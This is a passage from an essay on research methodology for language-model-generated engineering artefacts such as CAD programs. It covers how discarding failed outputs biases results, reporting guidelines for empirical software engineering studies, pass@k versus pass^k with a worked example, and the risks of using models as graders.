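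Discarding failed outputs also changes the mix of cases that remain. All 24 steps that Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to complete ended with a text over the length limit, so a data set built from the completed runs would probably have too few of the questions that need the longest notes. In CAD studies, leaving out failed parts raises the average shape score of a model that can build only easy parts.

The discarded items would also have shown what to fix. Zhan's pipeline for producing 100,000 CAD programs discarded or repeated any program that failed in the geometry kernel, but did not count the failures by cause. Its final records list 77 repeats caused by duplicate programs, but do not show which operations failed most often.

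Sometimes the available validator does not test what matters. Most of the zero scores in *Parametric CAD Bench v3* came from the benchmark's scoring of the CAD result, not from a program that crashed at the end. A filter that only checked whether the programs ran would have passed most of those parts.

Ignoring discarded failures is sound when items are easy to generate, the validator tests everything the engineer needs, and the lost items do not differ systematically from the rest. Malformed mutants in a large batch nearly meet these conditions. A single system model for a new product usually does not, because no program can check it against the engineer's intention and there is no batch to choose from.

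### What researchers should report

Twenty-two researchers have written guidelines that address many of these problems. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, separate requirements from recommendations, and they last revised the text in June 2026. Several of their points bear directly on failure rates:

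- State the model's version and settings.
- Explain why each measure suits the study. Citing earlier papers that used it is not enough.
- Repeat the experiment, justify the number of repetitions and report the spread of the results.
- Sort the failures into categories and give the frequency of each.
- Separate the ability under test from others that affect the score, such as following a JSON format.

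Current practice falls well short of this. Baltes and colleagues cite a survey of 572 code benchmarks in which 64% reported a single run without controlling for randomness. They also cite an attempt to reproduce 18 software engineering papers that used OpenAI models and had published their materials. Five of the papers had materials complete enough to run, and none of the original results could be fully reproduced.

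The artefact studies follow the guidelines unevenly. Cunha and Macedo ran GPT-5 three times but the other models once. Valle and colleagues identified four kinds of error but did not count how often each occurred. Verma counted every category and calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, because replies to the same question are not independent. The intervals for the failure rate are 2.7% to 7.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.6% to 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the data do not support ranking one model above the other.

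The guidelines also contrast two measures that can make the same model look excellent or poor. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k is the chance that all k succeed, much like reliable@k but with the same prompt each time. With n samples of which c are correct, the estimate for one task is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n samples. Suppose a model writes ten CAD programs for a part and six of them work. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten. Only 4 of these contain no working program, so pass@3 is 97%. In 20 of them all three programs work, so pass^3 is 17%. The high figure suits an engineer whose validator can pick out a working program. The low one suits an engineer who will use every program unchecked.

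Most later comparisons would be possible if studies of engineering artefacts reported the raw counts of items requested, items returned, items left after each check, attempts used, and separate artefacts that contained an error. Readers could then calculate the yield, the first-attempt rate and the degree of clustering without guessing at denominators.

Researchers also use language models as research tools, for instance to grade generated parts, and the grader's mistakes then affect the results. In *The Hidden Methodological Layer*, Gomes, Palomba and colleagues (2026) examined 50 software engineering studies that used models for research tasks such as classification and evaluation. They found that the studies substantially underreported the risks, including classification errors, bias in the evaluating model and results that depended on the wording of the prompt. They ask researchers to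 publish their prompts, settings and methods for checking the model's judgements. This request also applies to several CAD and SysML v2 results, because a difference between two such scores may come partly from the graders.
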